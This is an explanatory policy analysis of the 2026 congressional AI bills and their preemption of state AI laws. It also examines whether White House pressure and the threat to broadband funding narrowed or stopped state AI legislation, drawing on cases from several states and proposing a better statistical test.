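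Trahan's office named AB 2013 among the laws the June draft would preempt. The office objected that the California law applies to developers of every size, including startups and open-source projects, and wanted to concentrate disclosure duties on frontier companies. It described Illinois's law as one the draft would "federalize", though Illinois would still have lost its own audit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

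New York's chatbot rule is harder to classify under the June draft. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, expected laws on companion chatbots to survive. The Future of Privacy Forum was less certain about laws that require changes to how a company trains, tests or designs a model before release. A company could obey New York's ban on flattery by filtering a finished chatbot's replies or by retraining the model. New York could argue that it regulated only the product offered to children, while the company could argue that the rule forced it to change how it develops the model.

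The July bill settles that question by expressly protecting laws for minors. It would probably also spare AB 2013, because Section 9 covers disclosures about a model's training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. A developer could make only a weak argument that any description of training data meets this condition because it helps people judge whether a model is dangerous. Under that reading, the limit to catastrophic risk would have no effect.

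Under the July bill, Illinois could argue that its audit is not a "new" obligation, because Governor Pritzker signed the state's audit law before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. A court would probably reject this argument, since Section 9(b) forbids states to enforce such requirements as well as adopt them, and the sponsors named Illinois's law as a target. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting or defining the word "new".

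Under the November rewrite, whether Illinois could keep its audit depends on what "more protective" means. The yearly federal audit in the July bill is very similar to Illinois's, so the answer might depend on the penalties. Illinois allows up to $3 million per violation. The July bill allows $1 million but counts each day separately, so a four-day violation could cost $4 million. Illinois's law does not clearly prevent the state from charging several violations for the same day, so it is uncertain which penalty is higher. The answer could also depend on whether the comparison covers only the audits or the two laws as a whole.

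Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide which state laws qualify as an unresolved question. If the Commerce Department decided, an administration opposed to state AI laws could find that few qualified. If judges decided, companies could challenge one state law after another, and nobody would know for years which rules applied. A simpler test would preserve any state duty that a company can obey while obeying the federal law. Illinois's audit requirement would pass that test even if it added little.

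### When would the trade increase oversight?

A moratorium alone can only remove state duties, while a bill that also creates federal duties may increase or reduce oversight overall. A law that regulates companies directly is also easier to defend as constitutional than one that only bans state laws.

Bullock makes the strongest case for a trade. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and no agency has explicit power to write detailed auditing rules. He expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could refuse to license auditors with conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of those that did poor work. It could also set a minimum standard for safety frameworks. He says xAI's framework complies with California's law even though it describes the company's safety practices only in general terms.

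He nevertheless opposed the June draft because its preemption clause reached well beyond the subjects the draft regulated. He would accept Congress displacing state audit, disclosure and incident-reporting rules for catastrophic risk if it supplied federal rules on the same subjects. Section 9(b) of the July bill comes much closer to that, but the bill still has several gaps.

One gap comes from the revenue and spending thresholds. A frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework under California law, because its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not require this, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion, and Section 9(b) would probably stop California from enforcing its own requirement. By contrast, a startup with $60 million in revenue and $1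 billion in AI spending would face federal framework and audit duties that California does not impose. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so future rules could only reduce the number of companies covered.

The bill would also create a temporary gap, because Section 9(b) has no delayed start, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year after enactment. Read literally, the bill would make California stop enforcing its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one took effect. Legislators could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

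The third area in Section 9(b), incident reporting, is also wider than the federal duty that would replace state rules. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. Section 9(b) could therefore block a state from requiring a developer to report cases in which its chatbot encouraged an adult to commit suicide. The savings clause for minors would not protect such a rule, and the federal bill requires a report only if the event also counts as a critical safety incident.

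Even well-written federal duties would do little if the Commerce Department neglected them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Bullock still thinks a weak start could be worthwhile, because the executive branch would already have the legal powers it needed if further evidence of danger made it willing to act. That argument fits the June draft better than the July bill, because the June preemption would have expired after three years if Congress did nothing, while states would have to persuade Congress to repeal Section 9(b) of the July bill.

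The July bill reduces this risk by letting states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and sue developers for violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. This would be a new power for attorneys general in states without a frontier law. California, New York and Illinois could still enforce rules but could no longer set stricter ones.

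That loss would be more serious over time. Illinois added mandatory audits after California and New York had enacted laws without them, and the July bill then included nearly the same audit. Under Section 9(b), no state could have taken the next step, such as requiring audits of recursive self-improvement. The November rewrite would let states keep experimenting this way, but it would give up the single standard that Obernolte wants.

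### Who supported the bills?

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines, and that only a bipartisan law would survive changes of government. Much of the industry supported preemption in principle. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Worker and consumer advocates objected that preemption would take away tools states were already using. State lawmakers worried about losing their power to regulate, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

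Safety groups liked some of the federal duties but objected to the preemption of state laws that came with them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the June draft would turn the existing floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling. The group's statement, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026), warned that the draft would freeze laws protecting children, workers and consumers. That warning went further than the text. The draft preserved general laws and rules on the use of AI, though laws that also affected development were at risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

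The week Trahan released the draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Each party was divided. A House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft did not match the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter". The narrower July bill kept some bipartisan support. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, said feedback from researchers and advocates had produced a better, more targeted bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

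On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to regulate AI immediately, after reports of incidents that they said endangered the public. They asked Congress to leave state AI regulation in place and to let them enforce the federal rules too, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The July bill would meet only the second request, while a federal floor could largely satisfy both.

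### The election and the end of the session

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December on a package combining it with other parts of the June draft. Eleven bills from that draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 16, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates supported them.

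In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, a majority of voters said AI and data centers were a major influence on their vote. Lau and colleagues interpret the election as a mandate to address AI, but they do not give the wording of the poll question. The result also combines AI with data centers, so it would include voters who worried about a data center raising local electricity bills but had no opinion on whether federal law should override state law.

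The result made a ceiling on state laws less likely but did not guarantee a floor. Senate Democrats would need four more votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws, could veto a bill that kept the strictest of them. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 31 House Republicans, or slightly fewer House Republicans if Democrats won any undecided seats.

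By December 1 there was no sign of a House vote on the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan was considering advancing her revision without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so she would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the committees but have not settled which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

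## Did federal pressure change what states enacted?

Federal pressure stopped or narrowed some state AI bills in 2026, mostly in Republican-controlled states, according to legislators who worked on them. It is much less clear whether the pressure reduced the number of AI laws enacted nationwide. States enacted slightly fewer in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but the legislative calendar could explain the entire decrease.

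### Correcting the mid-2026 count

Brennen compared NYU's counts on the same date in both years.

| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| Data-center laws, counted separately | 27 | 28 |
| States with a new AI law | 39 | 29 |

He concludes that federal pressure may have limited the number of states that legislated, even if it did not dramatically reduce the number of laws. Both comparisons need correcting because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

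Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), a law firm's monthly update, lists AI laws that Texas and Nevada enacted in 2025. Montana and North Dakota probably enacted one too, since 46 of the 50 states had done so by the end of that year. All four sessions ended by early June, so their laws would have been in NYU's count for July 1, 2025. The legislative calendar therefore explains at least two of the ten missing states, and probably four. Among the other 46 states, which hold regular sessions in both years, the number with a new AI law fell from about 35 to 29.

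The same correction removes the fall in the number of laws. The American Enterprise Institute's figures for Texas (more than a quarter of 41 bills) imply at least 11 laws there in 2025, and MultiState lists at least two from Nevada. Subtracting those 13 from NYU's total leaves 108 laws in the other states by mid-2025, compared with 109 a year later. The comparison is approximate because the three organizations define AI laws differently.

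Even if the number of laws enacted held steady, it might have risen without federal pressure. State legislators were introducing more AI bills than ever in early 2026, according to the IAPP, and some bills carried over from 2025 already had support.

Nobody appears to have published a full-year total for 2026 by early December, but Brennen's figures set an upper limit on how many states enacted AI laws. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on July 1, ten were still in session. If all ten enacted one, the 2026 total would be 39 states, compared with 46 in 2025. Excluding the four states with no regular session in 2026, the 2025 total is still at least 42. So unless some states acted in special sessions, at least three that enacted AI laws in 2025 met again in 2026 and enacted none.

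### Broadband money and party control

Under the December 2025 executive order, states with "onerous" AI laws risk losing part of their BEAD broadband money. If that threat worked, the states with the most to lose should have been the least likely to enact AI laws. Brennen's averages for July 1 fit this pattern, but two large states account for much of the difference.

| Average BEAD funding per state | States with a 2026 AI law | States without one |
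|---|---|---|
| On July 1 | $742.2 million | $920.9 million |
| After moving California to the first group | $779.6 million | $873.7 million |
| After also leaving out Texas | $779.6 million | About $746 million |

California, with about $1.86 billion in BEAD funding, had not enacted an AI law by July 1. By September 30, Governor Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills sent to him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). Brennen had calculated in advance how a California law would change the average funding of states with and without AI laws, but his article swaps the two results. Adding California's $1.86 billion to the total for the 29 states with a law can raise their average only to about $780 million. He gives $873.7 million for them, which is the correct average for the states without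 a law.

Texas was allotted up to $3.3 billion in BEAD money, the Texas Tribune reported, but had no regular session in which to pass legislation. Excluding Texas, the states that legislated had slightly more BEAD money on average than those that did not.

A better comparison would also use the money each state has left over after broadband construction, rather than its total funding, because the order threatens only that money.

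Comparing states by party control is no more informative. By July 1, 2026, 61 percent of Republican-controlled states and 69 percent of Democratic-controlled states had a new AI law. These figures cover only 2026, so they can't show whether enactment fell more in Republican-controlled states, as might be expected because the White House lobbied Republican legislators in particular.

### Why the subjects changed

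Brennen found that states moved toward laws on child safety, data centers and consumer protection. The order had exempted child safety and data centers from the federal law it asked White House advisers to draft. He suggests these exemptions softened the order's chilling effect because they indicated which state laws federal officials were less likely to attack. He also thinks the two exempted subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway.

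The chatbot laws may instead reflect public concern. The Transparency Coalition reported in July that the effects of chatbots, particularly on children and teenagers, had become one of the most urgent AI issues for legislators of all parties. Parents' accounts of their children's self-harm would have pressured legislators whether or not Trump had signed an order.

States enacted barely more data-center laws than before, but the new ones were stricter. For about 15 years, states had done little about data centers except grant tax breaks. In 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to charge large users the cost of serving them, and Alabama gave its utility regulator a process for reviewing large contracts. Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions. Worry about electricity bills explains these laws more directly than the order does, since the order's exemption allowed legislators to act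 but didn't give them a reason to.

The order did not exempt consumer protection laws, but the White House said it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children (Fortune, 2026). That assurance gives legislators little guidance, because almost any AI law can be described as protecting consumers. Even Colorado's 2024 act, the only state law the order names, was titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

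Some of the decline in other subjects began before the order. Broad bills on algorithmic discrimination, for example, were already failing in 2025. Totals can also fall because states have already passed laws on a subject. A state that outlawed sexual deepfakes in 2025 has less left to legislate on them in 2026.

Legislators may also have written narrower bills to avoid lawsuits. Federal pressure would explain part of this caution, because the Justice Department supported xAI's case against Colorado. But xAI had sued California over the state's training-data law without federal help, so some of the caution would exist anyway.

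### Bills that legislators dropped or narrowed

The clearest evidence comes from Tennessee. Republican Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 originally resembled the frontier-model laws of California and New York. On April 7, 2026, he told a committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The amended bill covered only chatbots. A similar Republican bill in Nebraska was also narrowed to chatbots after White House officials contacted legislators there, although its sponsor did not comment on the reason.

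These amendments make the shift in subjects that Brennen describes harder to interpret. If a legislature narrows a frontier-model bill to chatbots and passes it, a tracker counts one more chatbot law but doesn't record that the bill lost its requirement for developers to publish their plans for managing risk.

In Louisiana, six legislators confirmed that they were shelving seven of the nearly 20 AI bills filed that year, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on health insurers' use of AI because he feared it would cost the state broadband money. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills at the request of Governor Jeff Landry's office. One would have protected musicians from AI imitations, and the other would have made employers disclose their use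 of AI. Cox said that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money."

The timing suggests that direct lobbying mattered more than the order. Louisiana legislators filed their bills in February or later, at least two months after Trump signed the order, and Cox said the "grumblings" started only after that. There were other influences too. The Senate president, Cameron Henry, mentioned worries about disrupting technology that hospitals already use, and the Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, had urged legislators to back off.

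Luneau's and Cox's explanations are fairly credible, because both wanted their bills to pass and had little reason to invent an obstacle. There was also a precedent in 2025, when a California Democrat, Tasha Boerner, pulled a bill requiring $15 internet plans after learning that it could endanger the state's BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). The threat could therefore influence Democrats as well as Republicans.

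Virginia's case was similar. Cliff Hayes, who chairs the House of Delegates technology committee, had proposed a way to certify trusted AI providers. WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) reports that he turned the bill into a study because, he said, $1.48 billion in state broadband funding was at stake. That is probably Virginia's entire allocation, far more than the order puts at risk, so uncertainty about the penalty may have made the threat more effective. Delegate Sam Rasoul did pass a law on AI in schools. He had wanted a mandate, but the law provides for data collection and guidance, and he said the bill was designed "not to encroach" on the order.

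Florida is harder to interpret. The state Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up. WGCU (2026) quotes Perez as saying that Trump's order had made AI policy a federal responsibility and a matter of national security. FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update* reports that Perez was also feuding with DeSantis and had promised that the House would not be a "rubber stamp" for the governor. The order may have been his main reason, or a convenient justification for blocking a rival's bill.

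A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286, the transparency and child-safety bill, before the White House sent its memo opposing the bill on February 12. Days later, the House majority leader had the bill set aside during floor debate, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told Axios, in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), that the memo had created enough confusion to doom it. State Senator Daniel McCay had objections unrelated to federal pressure. He was skeptical of technology regulation in general and noted that HB 286 went beyond child safety, according to Future Caucus, an organization of younger legislators. But the memo was probably decisive, given that the bill had unanimous committee support beforehand and was abandoned days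 afterward.

HB 286 also shows that the order's exemptions did not reliably protect bills. The law firm Mintz (2026) pointed out that its sponsor had presented it as a child-safety measure. Louisiana legislators shelved a bill limiting chatbots' contact with children, and Florida legislators weakened a data-center bill after the administration objected. However, three Louisiana bills on sexual images of minors each passed one chamber unanimously.

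Together, these accounts cover 13 bills. Legislators stopped nine, replaced one with a study and narrowed three. About one in eight AI bills became law in 2025, so at that rate the ten that were stopped or replaced would have produced one or two laws. Several had better prospects than the average bill, and public accounts omit bills that legislators never filed. Even so, federal pressure could have ended all ten without visibly changing the national total of more than 100 laws.

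### States that went ahead

New York enacted the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026). Illinois enacted its audit law for frontier developers the following July, and in September Newsom signed SB 947 on automated dismissals, a subject outside the order's exemptions.

Some Republicans also resisted. DeSantis said the order "can't block the states" (Costeines, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*, 2025). In March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Republican-controlled Iowa restricted health insurers' use of AI the same year Luneau gave up on doing so in Louisiana.

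Democratic governors could defy the White House more easily because they had little to gain from its goodwill. Industry opposition had also weakened in places. Engine reported that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described this kind of state lawmaking as a route to a national standard. Illinois's success therefore does not show that federal pressure was weak, since the bill also had OpenAI's support.

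### A better test

A stronger study would compare the subjects that the order targeted with those it exempted, before and after December 2025. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Using the share of bills that became law, the calculation is:

effect = (targeted share in 2026 − targeted share in 2024) − (exempted share in 2026 − exempted share in 2024)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the share fell from 16 to 10 percent for targeted subjects and from 16 to 14 percent for exempted ones. Something unrelated to the order might explain the two-percentage-point fall in both groups. The estimated effect would be the additional four-point fall in targeted subjects.

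The year 2024 is a better baseline than 2025 for two reasons. The same four legislatures had no regular session in 2024 and 2026, and most others were in the second year of a two-year session in both years. Also, the moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 could have discouraged state legislators that year, even before Trump signed his order.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the order. That assumption fails for chatbot bills, because public concern about chatbots grew so quickly. A researcher could exclude those bills and check whether the result holds for other exempted subjects, such as government purchasing of AI.

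The exempted group is also an imperfect comparison because federal pressure affected it. White House opposition to child-safety bills would lower the exempted share and make the order's effect look smaller. If legislators shifted their effort to exempted subjects because they seemed safer, the exempted share would rise and the effect would look larger. Researchers would need to classify each bill by its original text and record which duties survived. Otherwise, they would count Tennessee's bill as a chatbot bill unaffected by federal pressure.

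A further comparison could separate the effect of the money from that of the lobbying by checking whether targeted bills failed more often in states with the most unspent BEAD money or in states where White House officials had contacted legislators. It should also account for factors that already made some states more likely to legislate, such as the AI committees that Parinandi and colleagues linked to consumer-protection laws in research cited by Migineishvili and colleagues. If states with such committees were also less exposed to federal pressure, a simple comparison would overstate the effect of that pressure. With only 46 legislatures in session, moderate effects would be hard to distinguish from chance.

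All 50 state legislatures will meet in 2027, as they did in 2025, which will allow another comparison. Hayes has promised new AI bills in Virginia for 2027, including rules on children's chatbots.
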